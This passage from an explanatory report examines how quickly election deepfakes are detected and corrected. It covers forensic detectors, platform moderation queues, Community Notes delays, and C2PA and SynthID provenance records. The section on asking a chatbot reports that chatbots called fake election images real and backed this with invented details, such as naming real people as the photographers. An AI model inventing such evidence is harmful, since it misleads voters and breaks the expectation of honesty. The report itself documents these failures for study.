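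Some of the disagreement was about what counts as AI-generated. Hive and Sightengine flagged 27% of the lightly edited images, and ScamAI flagged 93%. Both results are defensible, since AI had altered the files but the events were as shown. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as evidence in a court case against protesters. According to Wojciak and anlen, human experts found that the detector had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle added to point out a detail.

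Such a mistake can feed a rumour. During the war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter claims that he was dead or badly injured. Hive gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and people circulated that figure as proof of his death. Blachez and colleagues think the detector reacted to a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background. A comparison with other pictures of the same café established that the video was real.

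A figure such as 96.9% describes how closely a file resembles the fakes in the detector's training data. It is not the probability that the clip is fake, which also depends on what else is known. The café exists, the prime minister's own account posted the video, and his government had strong reason to show that he was alive. Hive's score reflects none of this. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that fact-checkers often tell Witness they find such scores hard to interpret.

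Real-world audio is even harder to verify. Detectors do well when one person speaks clearly with no background noise. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak describe a recording attributed to Georgia's president in which loud music hid the traces experts were looking for, and a supposed phone call by an Indian politician in which overlapping voices hindered the analysis. Detectors failed on an intercepted walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's war because radio speech occupies different frequencies from the speech in their training data. Leaked phone calls, a popular form of political fake, tend to combine several of these problems.

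The language of a clip can also affect how long verification takes. In 2025 the Force's specialists received recordings in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, which were not in the detectors' training data. Someone who knows the language can compensate for a weak detector. A linguist who was a native Spanish speaker, for example, helped confirm from rhythm and grammar that one recording of Morales was authentic. But when no specialist knew the local language, the team had to rely on the software and had no way to spot its mistakes. Verifying a clip in a less widely spoken language may therefore have to wait until someone finds a suitable expert, or go ahead without one.

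Even a perfect AI detector would miss a human impersonator. Fact-checkers who had a recording of a Georgian clergyman withdrawing his support for protesters therefore asked Witness both whether AI had made it and whether he was really speaking. Specialists can compare a voice with authentic samples. In the case of Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, they made an AI clone of his voice and compared it with the recording. These comparisons take skill, time and plenty of authentic speech, which is hard to find for a local candidate.

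Researchers who label media for a benchmark also refuse to rely on one score. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) labels an audio clip fake only if at least two detectors score it above 80% and there is another reason to think it is fake, such as implausible content. It labels some clips "unknown", such as those with an off-camera voice whose original source the researchers cannot find. A newspaper with two days until the vote would be wise to be as strict, but a verdict of "unknown" would not help its readers much.

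Proving that a clip is genuine is harder than proving it fake. One clear trace of AI can show that a clip is fake, but the absence of traces may only mean that the forger was skilled or that the copy is too poor to show them. For example, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake. Specialists concluded that the video was authentic but had difficulty presenting evidence for this. The liar's dividend therefore tends to last longest when the recording is real, because checkers need more time to refute the lie.

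### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot is the quickest check available to most voters and one of the least reliable. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots. Researchers used AI tools to make fake election material, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and an official-looking government memo, then asked the chatbots whether it was authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

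Some of the wrong answers came with invented evidence. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that chatbots had linked the fake pictures to particular events and named real people as the photographers. A voter would probably find such details more convincing than a bare "yes, it's real".

In August, a California law began to require hidden labels in AI-generated images, but Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots did not check for them. Norden named Gemini as an exception because it had started to read the labels and warn users that a missing label did not prove an image was real.

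VendorBench gives figures for seven general-purpose models. Gemini did best, catching 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagging one of the 21 real photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 35% and flagged none of the real photographs, while GLM-5.2 flagged all of them. Developers have since released newer models, so individual figures may be out of date.

Chatbots that draw on published fact-checks can help spread a finding, but they don't make the original check any faster. Full Fact asked several chatbots about AI-generated pictures of the Earth, then asked again after publishing its own article. Grok and one Gemini model now gave the right answer and drew on the fact-check, but two other Gemini models were still wrong.

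### Searching three million posts

A fact-checker usually starts with a clip that somebody already suspects. But an authority that wants to find fakes early has to search ordinary posts, nearly all of which are harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose that 3 million posts contain 100 fakes, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Then

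fakes flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90

harmless posts flagged = 2,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 3,000

share of alerts that are right = 90 / 3,090 ≈ 2.9%

At five minutes per alert, 3,090 alerts would take about 258 hours to review. A small team could manage this over a month-long campaign, although someone would have to be on duty at night. But five minutes is enough only when a reviewer can decide by looking at the post. If every alert needed the six hours that AFP spent on the Slovak recording, the work would take one person about ten years.

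The same detector can be very useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a clip is fake. The second column of figures uses the 13.33% false-alarm rate from NewsGuard's test.

| | Chance that a flagged item is fake, with 0.1% false alarms | With 13.33% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A random post from the 3 million | 2.9% | 0.02% |
| A clip that already has a 50% chance of being fake | 99.9% | 87% |

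At the higher rate, the search would produce about 400,000 false alarms. NewsGuard's images were few and came from a war, so the rate for everyday posts may differ. But the 0.1% rate is also an assumption, and none of the tests described here was large enough to confirm it.

Britain's Electoral Commission tried using an AI system to find deepfakes during the local elections of May 2026. According to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026), the system analysed about 3 million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these to be seriously misleading, and the commission referred them to social media companies or the police.

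| | Worked example | UK pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Posts searched | 3 million | About 3 million |
| Posts flagged | 3,090 | 147 |
| Worth acting on | 90 (2.9%) | 10 (6.8%) |
| Missed | 10 | Not known |

Even if all the other 137 flagged posts had been mistakes, the system would have wrongly flagged fewer than one post in 20,000, a far lower rate than in the example. However, the two columns count different things. The commission was looking for content that could undermine the running of the election, so its staff may have set aside some real deepfakes because they were harmless. A detector can also produce few alerts by missing most of the fakes, so a short list doesn't prove that the system is accurate. To find out how many fakes it missed, the commission would have to check a sample of the posts that the system passed. With fakes as rare as in the example, a random sample of 30,000 posts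 would contain only about one fake.

The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, wants the system to alert candidates and parties within three hours of a deepfake's first appearance, "because that's the sort of time for it to go viral". The alert doesn't identify who made the fake, because tracing them usually takes weeks or months and the election would be over by then. Staff only have to decide whether the item meets the threshold for a warning.

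An alert that arrives after three hours can achieve more if the fake spreads slowly. If the fake spreads like the median tweet in Pfeffer and colleagues' data, with a half-life of 79.5 minutes, about 79% of its views have happened by then. With a half-life of 17 hours, only about 12% have. The candidate still has to respond after the alert, since the public learns nothing until somebody publishes a denial or a finding. Still, an alert after three hours would have reached Šimečka's party just as the Slovak recording arrived on Facebook, where most of its spread was still to come.

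Three hours is a target, and the published totals from the pilot do not show whether staff met it. Rangarajan doubts that the Electoral Commission is the right body for large-scale monitoring and thinks others could do it better. Computing time could become a problem at that scale, unlike when checking a single clip. A service that takes 21.9 seconds per item would need about two years to check 3 million items one at a time, though a company can shorten this by running many copies of the software at once.

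### An alibi, a site visit or a denial

People can check the claims in some fakes without studying the file, as railway staff did at Lancaster in about 90 minutes. Such checks work equally well however realistic the fake is, which will matter more as image generators improve.

An alibi works the same way. Suppose a video shows a mayor accepting cash in a hotel on Tuesday evening, while the council's own webcast shows the mayor chairing a meeting across town. A reporter needs only the webcast and somebody who can confirm the time. But an alibi can't contradict a clip that doesn't indicate a date or place, and a forger can leave these out, especially easily in an audio recording.

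When there is no place to visit and no alibi to check, the quickest check is usually to ask the person in the clip. Tódová could say without any equipment whether the conversation in the Slovak recording had taken place, which no specialist could know from the file.

The trouble is that a guilty person would probably say the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recording has a 50% chance of being genuine, that everyone denies a fake one, and that 80% of people also deny a genuine one. After a denial, the chance that the recording is genuine is

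(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The denial lowers the probability that the recording is genuine by only six points. If just 20% of people would deny a genuine recording, the probability would fall to 17%. Ghana's vice-presidential candidate and Mubarak Ardol in Sudan both denied recordings that specialists found authentic, so voters have some reason to assume the higher figure for politicians.

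Other denials deserve more trust. Catherine Connolly had a stake in the Irish election, but that hardly weakened her denial, because a candidate is the best authority on whether she has withdrawn. The Arlington fire department had little to gain from hiding an explosion at the Pentagon that thousands of people would have heard. A denial is also more useful if it includes something others can check, such as where the person was at the time.

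A newspaper can report a denial before the forensic analysis is finished, provided it says who is denying what and that nobody independent has confirmed the denial yet. In Slovakia, AFP's analysis came almost six hours after Denník N's denial.

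## How fast platforms act and how many viewers a correction reaches

Facebook labelled the Slovak recording after AFP published its analysis. Many reported posts never get a label or even a human review, and by the time a platform does act, most of the audience has often already seen the post.

### Where a report gets stuck

Most large platforms handle a complaint about a post in roughly the same steps. A user, an outside organisation with a priority channel or the platform's own software flags the post. A program ranks the flags, because there are far too many for people to read. A reviewer or another program then compares the post with the platform's rules. The platform may remove the post, block it in one country, label it, show it to fewer people or leave it alone. The person who complained can usually appeal, which puts the post in another queue.

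In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video in which a Labour Party councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. Two people, including the councillor, reported it. Meta's software did not prioritize the post for human review, so it stayed up. Both appealed, and again no human reviewed it. The video and the album it belonged to drew more than 5,000 views.

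This history comes from the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label. The Board disagreed and ordered the video's removal on 17 September 2026, about ten months after it appeared.

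A majority of the Board based that order on Meta's ban on hateful conduct, because the video accused refugees as a group of rape. If the video had broken only the rules on misinformation, the majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. So if the fake councillor had instead announced that she was leaving her party, the Board would probably have ordered a label at most.

In other cases that reached the Oversight Board, posts stalled at different stages. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* concerns a video of Péter Magyar, whose party won in April 2026. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a manipulated video of a protest. The Board also examined a sexualised video of a woman on Instagram.

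| Fake | Who or what flagged it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish councillor | Two users | No human reviewed the reports or the appeals |
| Péter Magyar | 209 users in 20 days | One report went to review, where an automated decision left the video up |
| Protest | Meta's software | Meta reduced its visibility outside the US, but fact-checkers never got to it |
| Woman on Instagram | Meta's software the next day, then two users | It got no priority for human review, and nobody reviewed the appeal |

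The Magyar and protest videos each had about 100,000 views or more. More than 200 complaints about the same video led to only one review, so asking supporters to report a fake may achieve very little. These cases can't show how often the process fails, because people appeal to the Board when they are unhappy with the outcome. An appeal can also end without a decision. In 2024, the Board criticised Meta for automatically closing appeals about sexual images after 48 hours, according to ABC News' *Meta's Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update*.

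The Oversight Board made nine recommendations after the councillor's case and a second one about a young Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that Meta had 60 days to respond. According to Bell (2026), writing for the technology site Engadget, the Board wants Meta to prioritise AI content when somebody reports it. That would address the problem in the councillor's case if Meta's software can tell which reported posts are AI-made.

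### What happened to 177 flags in Ireland

Priority channels are supposed to avoid these queues. During elections in the EU, the signatories of a voluntary code on disinformation run a Rapid Response System, which lets outside monitors flag posts that seem to break a platform's rules. The platforms agree to review these posts quickly but do not have to act on them. Google (for YouTube), Meta, Microsoft (for LinkedIn) and TikTok took part during Ireland's presidential election in October 2025. X, which left the code in 2023, did not.

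EDMO's Irish hub flagged 177 items over about five weeks. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, report that the platforms acted on 87 of them, or 49%. But 49 of the 87 were photographs or videos of ballots, which Irish law forbids people to share before the polls close. The platforms removed or blocked every one of these. A picture of a ballot needs no fact-checking, so these items show how quickly platforms can act when the rule is clear. Leaving them out changes the ranking of the platforms completely:

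| Platform | Acted on, all items | Acted on, without ballot pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 22 of 37 (59%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| TikTok | 27 of 50 (54%) | 20 of 43 (47%) |
| YouTube | 14 of 29 (48%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Facebook | 24 of 54 (44%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 87 of 177 (49%) | 38 of 128 (30%) |

Of the 85 items that the hub flagged as election disinformation, the platforms acted on 13 (15%). All 13 were among the 26 AI-generated items. YouTube acted on eight of its nine AI-generated items, mostly by adding a label, and TikTok removed five of its ten. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of their seven. Meta did, however, remove the account behind the fake Connolly bulletin after a newspaper contacted it.

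The published response times average 6 hours for TikTok, 8 for Meta and about 20 for LinkedIn. Since LinkedIn never acted on anything, its 20 hours can only be the time it took to reply or reach a decision. If O'Brien and Culloty calculated the other averages the same way, they don't measure how long the platforms took to act. The averages also exclude the time an item was online before the hub found it. The platforms generally dealt with flags within 24 hours, but many items stayed up for days.

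A published fact-check did not guarantee action either. A quotation falsely attributed to a High Court judge cast doubt on whether the nomination process was constitutional. The hub reported six versions of the quotation to Meta, along with a fact-check by TheJournal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland. Meta replied that the posts broke no rules. TikTok removed one of five posts claiming that the government had banned candidates from running, and could not explain why it kept the other four.

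The hub chose what to flag and judged for itself what broke the rules, so it may have been wrong in some cases where a platform refused to act. TheJournal's fact-checkers also belong to the hub, so TheJournal has some stake in how platforms treat fact-checks. Still, neither point explains why TikTok treated near-identical posts differently.

Other EDMO hubs carried out similar studies in 2025 and 2026, according to FuJo's *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted to protect Ireland's 2025 presidential election* (2026). In the case of Hungary's Magyar video, ordinary users waited 20 days for Meta to send one report for review, while the Irish hub's flags to Meta took an average of eight hours. The priority channel looks far quicker, but the comparison is weak because it rests on one Hungarian video posted months before the vote.

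### How a Community Note reaches publication

X relies on its own users for corrections. Contributors to Community Notes propose short notes on posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The main formula, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains in detail, predicts each rating as

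rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general baseline and i_u measures how generous the rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n, account for ratings that reflect political agreement. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness score. To be shown, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet some further conditions. The software recalculates the scores every hour, then briefly holds a successful note before showing it. A note's status can change during its first two weeks.

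The formula also pulls the score of any note with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has *k* real ratings, their average surplus over what the raters' generosity and viewpoints would predict must be at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

| Ratings received | Average surplus needed |
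|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |

A note with five ratings needs a surplus larger than the highest possible rating, so it has practically no chance of being published. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met the formula's other main conditions. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many of these notes will never get enough ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established contributors after their first day.

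Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes that X has already published. In a simulation on past data, this rule would have published 35,945 additional notes, but the notes that X also published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

### How late the notes are

The long waits that *Beyond the Crowd* found on health posts are not unusual. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measures the total delay and the part that comes after someone writes a note. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median from *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026).

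| Source | Interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* | Post to first helpful note | 15.3 h | 65.7 h |
| *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* | Writing of the note to helpful status | 6.2 h | 21.7 h |
| Chuai and colleagues | Post to display of the note | 18.1 h | not given |
| Laprevotte | Post to display of the note | not given | 26 h |

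The means are much higher than the medians because some notes take days to appear. All these figures leave out notes that never appear. X shows only about 9% of proposed notes, and it shows none on 91% of posts that have at least one proposed note.

Community Notes are still quicker than many professional fact-checks. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 American midterms in which the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared. AFP's fact-check in Slovakia took under ten hours, so professionals can be much faster when they treat a case as urgent.

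According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), notes take 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by the time a post reaches its half-life. The simple model from the beginning gives nearly the same result as the 80% figure. With the average repost half-life of 6.25 hours that Arora and colleagues cite, it puts 81% of reposts in the first 15 hours.

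A note slows any further spread. Chuai and colleagues studied 237,180 posts with notes, which users had reposted more than 431 million times, and estimate that a note cuts later reposts by 61.2% on average. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimates that notes cut reposts by 46.1% and likes by 44.1% in spring 2023, and views by less.

In the model, about 87% of reposts have already happened after 18.1 hours, so cutting the rest by 61.2%, the larger estimate, prevents about 8% of the total. A note displayed after three hours would prevent about 44%, if early notes work as well as late ones. Laprevotte also mentions research finding that the introduction of Community Notes reduced engagement with misinformation only slightly overall, as one would expect when most notes are so late.

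### Have AI writers made notes faster?

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, and people still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of notes shown by 86%. The largest, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's surviving note came first 60% of the time.

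Miller and colleagues run Community Notes for SpaceXAI, the company behind X, and built the Community Writer. Their evaluation compares writers with one another but does not report how long it took for a note to appear on a post before and after AI writers arrived. It shows that AI has increased the supply of notes and often writes the earliest draft, but not how many hours sooner viewers see a note.

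An AI writer must also wait for a post to reach its feed, which happens after users have asked for a note or otherwise signalled doubt. In the feed that requires the least evidence of doubt, the median post is 185 minutes old when it arrives, although a tenth arrive within nine minutes. In the most selective feed, the median is 604 minutes. If a note took 6.2 hours from writing to approval, as in the 2025 data, an AI note on a typical post in the fastest feed would appear a little over nine hours after the post. This estimate is rough because it adds medians from different samples, but even on this fairly favourable timing, about 64% of reposts would happen before the note appeared.

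Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. On the 814 posts that received both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. Raters generally preferred the AI notes, but on posts about AI-generated content the advantage was small or statistically unclear. Li and Bakker suggest that their writer does best on topics with authoritative sources, such as medicine. There are seldom such sources on a new deepfake until somebody has investigated it.

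Combining people and AI has so far been slower still. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that these take longer to reach a verdict than other notes. Only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of those by people alone. The revisions improved the notes, but the median collaborative note had only five raters, counting everyone who rated any version. Three quarters of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note, so these may also have been harder or less popular cases.

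### Where Meta still uses professional fact-checkers

Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with its own version of Community Notes, but it still works with professional fact-checkers outside the country. In August 2026, O'Brien and Culloty described TheJournal as Meta's current partner in Ireland, and Full Fact in Britain rated the false Maduro picture under the same programme in January. Fact-checkers in the Philippines had also labelled videos similar to the protest video that got stuck in Meta's queue.

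American users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads therefore depend more on volunteers. Laprevotte reports that Meta's system publishes only 6% of proposed notes, and that Meta considers it too slow and too open to manipulation to extend to more countries. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could keep a helpful note from appearing. A campaign that benefits from a fake posted late in the race would only need to delay the note until the polls close.

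### How many people are left to warn

Pfeffer and colleagues found that a tweet's views per second peak on average 72 seconds after posting, and that about 95% of tweets get practically no views after a day. Other material lasts longer. *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages* reports that Facebook pages receive 97% of a post's reactions within a week. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* also reports that most views come within a week, rising and falling each day as people wake and sleep.

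The table uses the earlier formula to show how much of the audience has gone by the time a platform acts. The 80-minute figure is the median for tweets, the 6.25-hour figure is for reposts rather than views, and the 17-hour figure corresponds to the median item in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*.

| Platform acts after | Half-life of 80 minutes | Half-life of 6.25 hours | Half-life of 17 hours |
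|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 96% | 49% | 22% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 59% | 28% |
| 18.1 hours | practically 100% | 87% | 52% |

Six and eight hours are the average response times for TikTok and Meta in Ireland, counted from when a post is flagged. The real shares would be higher because they would include any spread before the flag. None of the half-lives comes from TikTok, where they may be different. Still, the table suggests that a response within hours can be worthwhile for a video that spreads slowly or comes back in waves, but is nearly useless for an ordinary tweet.

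No one seems to have published how many viewers a correction reached for any of the election fakes described earlier, but data on Community Notes allow a rough estimate. If a note appears when a post has reached 80% of its audience, about 20% see the post with its note. X also notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to the post, but not those who only watched the video. Only about 9% of posts with a proposed note ever show one, so across all such posts, roughly 2% of viewers would see the post with its note. The true share is probably higher, because popular posts attract more raters, which makes their notes more likely to be published.

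Acting faster would help even if labels had only a weak effect. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* simulates Twitter intervening against false news articles after different delays. It assumes that a fact-check label makes users 25% less likely to share an article and 17% less likely to believe it, and that strong limits on visibility make the article 75% less likely to appear in people's feeds. In the simulations, the later any kind of intervention starts, the fewer people it protects among those likely to believe the article.

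### What a correction does to the people it reaches

Corrections generally reduce belief in false claims. *Trust the crowd* tested fact-checks of false written claims about homelessness and found that crowdsourced fact-checks lowered people's confidence in the claims as effectively as expert ones. That is encouraging for platforms that have switched to volunteers, though such claims are very different from a video of a politician.

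A correction may change what viewers believe about a deepfake without fully undoing its effect. Fact-checks reduced the damage in Dan's experiment, but in the study Petrova describes, viewers' suspicion of a fake did not fully protect the politician.

The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested explicit warnings in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026). In three experiments with several hundred participants in total, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had read a warning that the video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even some who said they believed the warning.

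These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. A viewer can accept that a councillor never said the words attributed to her and still like her a little less, perhaps because the scene is easy to remember or seems to fit what they already thought of her. But judging a stranger's guilt in an experiment is quite different from choosing between parties one has known for years, so the size of the effect on votes remains uncertain.

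How much this matters depends on how many people see the correction. In the worked example at the beginning, a correction that reached 20% of the believers persuaded 28,125 people. If one in five of them still voted as the forger hoped, despite accepting the correction, that would be 5,625 people, far fewer than the 225,000 believers the correction never reached. If it reached 80%, it would persuade 112,500 people, and 22,500 of them would still vote that way. Low reach is probably the bigger problem for most corrections today.

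### Removing a file that has copies

Removing a post stops all later views, whereas a note only reduces them. But removal doesn't tell people who have already seen the post that it was fake, and they can no longer go back to it and find a correction. A platform could replace the file with an explanation, or notify everyone who had watched the fake.

Removing a fake also prevents fewer views once people have copied the file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake would get another 250,000 views if left up, 100,000 of them on copies on other platforms or in private chats. Deleting the original from one platform would prevent at most 150,000 views, and may prevent fewer because some people who can't find the original will look for a copy.

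Within one company's services, software can catch many of the copies. Neowin's *Meta should improve safety mechanisms for the victims of explicit AI deepfakes* describes how Meta keeps a bank of images it has deleted and uses it to remove new uploads of them automatically. In the 2024 case the article covers, Meta had relied on media reports to decide what to add, which works better for a famous politician than for a local councillor. X uses similar matching to show an existing note on other posts with the same picture or video. Cropping or re-recording a file can make it harder to match.

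O'Brien and Culloty point out that YouTube's label for synthetic content appears beside or over the video on the site but is missing from a downloaded copy. During the Irish election, TikTok banned several accounts that posted fakes, but six months later two of the people behind them seemed to be active there again.

One platform could show corrections written on another when the same claim appears on both. Arora and colleagues took 340 false or misleading claims that had received notes on X in the last week of May 2026 and searched for them on Bluesky, a smaller network. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts. X had already approved a note on the claim before 438 of those posts appeared, so Bluesky could have shown the correction immediately.

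Their software for finding such matches was right 72.6% of the time, so more than a quarter of the notes it attached would have been on the wrong posts. Arora and colleagues also excluded claims closely tied to pictures or videos, including those about AI-generated media. A system for deepfakes would have to recognise the file as well as the claim, and it could not help with the first copy, because no one would have written a note to reuse yet.

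## Signed origin records and watermarks

Platforms and fact-checkers start work after a fake appears. Cameras and AI generators can do part of that work earlier by attaching a record of a file's origin or hiding a mark in the file when they create it. Software can then read the record or mark in seconds. Gazis and colleagues describe this as asking "where did this come from?" instead of "does it look fake?"

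### What a camera records and signs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of more than 300 members, publishes the main standard for recording a media file's provenance, meaning its origin and history. It calls these records Content Credentials. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as an example. In an election, that could be a photograph taken outside a polling station with a camera that supports the standard.

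1. The camera writes down facts about the picture, such as details of the camera itself, and adds a thumbnail. Every record must also list what happened to the file, for example "created" or "edited".
2. The camera calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Changing even one pixel would produce a different code.
3. It signs the list of facts, including the hash, with a secret digital key. Other people's software can check the signature with a matching public key but can't produce a new one.
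4. It stores the record inside the picture file.

A certificate from a recognised authority identifies who holds the key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check websites, and PDF signatures have used it since 2000 (C2PA, 2025).

Suppose a newspaper then crops the picture. The crop changes the hash, so the camera's record no longer matches the file. If the editing program supports the standard, it signs a new record that lists the crop and keeps the camera's record as an "ingredient". An ingredient can also be a clip used in a longer video or a prompt given to an AI generator. If the picture passes through a program that writes no records, the history has a gap, but the next signer can still vouch for the file from then on.

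A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one and checks the signature. It then looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities and confirms that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, which a time stamp from an independent service can show. Finally, it displays the recorded facts. The check doesn't depend on whether the picture looks real, so better generators don't make it less reliable.

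### A mark in the pixels

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. OpenAI adopted one such watermark, Google's SynthID, for images in May 2026 alongside C2PA records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the version for images works. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, looks for the resulting pattern in any picture it receives, without needing the original. The mark can also carry a short message, which can help distinguish one generator from another.

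The smallest change to a file breaks its match with a C2PA hash, whereas the watermark should survive everyday changes such as compression. But the decoder's result is only statistical. When Gowal and colleagues compared several watermarks, they set each decoder to wrongly find a mark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The detector in the earlier search of 3 million posts had the same false-alarm rate, so here too a positive result is much more reliable for a clip somebody already suspects than for a random post.

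Members of the public can upload a file to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. For videos, Google says Gemini checks the sound and the pictures separately and reports which segments carry the watermark. It accepts at most 90 seconds, which is shorter than the Slovak recording.

In July 2026, Google's SynthID watermark helped expose a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital. He had been admitted on 14 June, and the picture spread on Reddit and X. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* reports that Snopes found the watermark and declared the picture AI-generated on 8 July. The watermark had survived screenshots and reposts on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Neither article gives the date the picture first appeared, so it is unknown how long verification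 took.

Gemini has also given wrong answers about watermarks. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying, and The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about it three times. Gemini first said that Google's AI had manipulated the picture, then called it authentic, and finally said that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that when users uploaded more files in the same chat, Gemini kept repeating the result for the first one. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed this.

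Tools built only for detection have had trouble too. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran 243 tests on AI companies' own detection tools in August 2026. Only one of the dedicated detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

### Four possible results

| Result | What a viewer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record of capture | A device with a trusted certificate recorded the file, and nobody has changed it since except as listed | Whether somebody staged the scene, and whether the caption is true |
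| Valid record of generation | An AI tool made or altered the file | How much it altered, and whether the event happened |
| Broken record | The file no longer matches what somebody signed | Whether the change was innocent |
| No record | Very little | Almost everything |

A valid record of capture rules out the simplest kind of forgery, passing off a generated picture as a photograph. But a camera records whatever is in front of it, including a screen. Whoever re-recorded the clip of Israeli strikes in Tehran from a monitor could have obtained a valid record for the new file, whether or not the footage on the monitor was real.

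A record showing that a file was AI-generated is the most useful result for a fact-checker in a hurry. If a supposed snapshot of a candidate taking a bribe came entirely from an AI generator, it is no evidence of a bribe. A SynthID mark supports the same conclusion, with a small chance of error. But the mark alone, like the detectors in NewsGuard's test, may not distinguish a light edit from an invented missile.

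A broken record is easy to misread as proof of forgery. Platforms change a file's data whenever they resize or compress it, and if they keep the old record without adding a new one, the record no longer matches the file. Unless there is some other sign of tampering, it is safer to treat a file with a broken record as if it had no record.

None of the four results makes a caption true. Suppose the photograph from the polling station shows a locked door at 6 a.m., an hour before voting starts, and somebody posts it with the words "Officials are turning voters away". The claim is false even though the record is correct, but the record can help refute it by showing the time. A time stamp could also have exposed the 2024 video that people shared as footage of the American strikes on Venezuela. An accurate AI label doesn't make the events in a video real either, and the bridge collapse in the Chongqing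 video was still fake.

### How much a missing record counts

How suspicious a missing record is depends on how many genuine files have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the clips a fact-checker receives are genuine and that fakes never carry a valid record of capture. Let *s* be the share of genuine clips that still have a readable record when they arrive. Then

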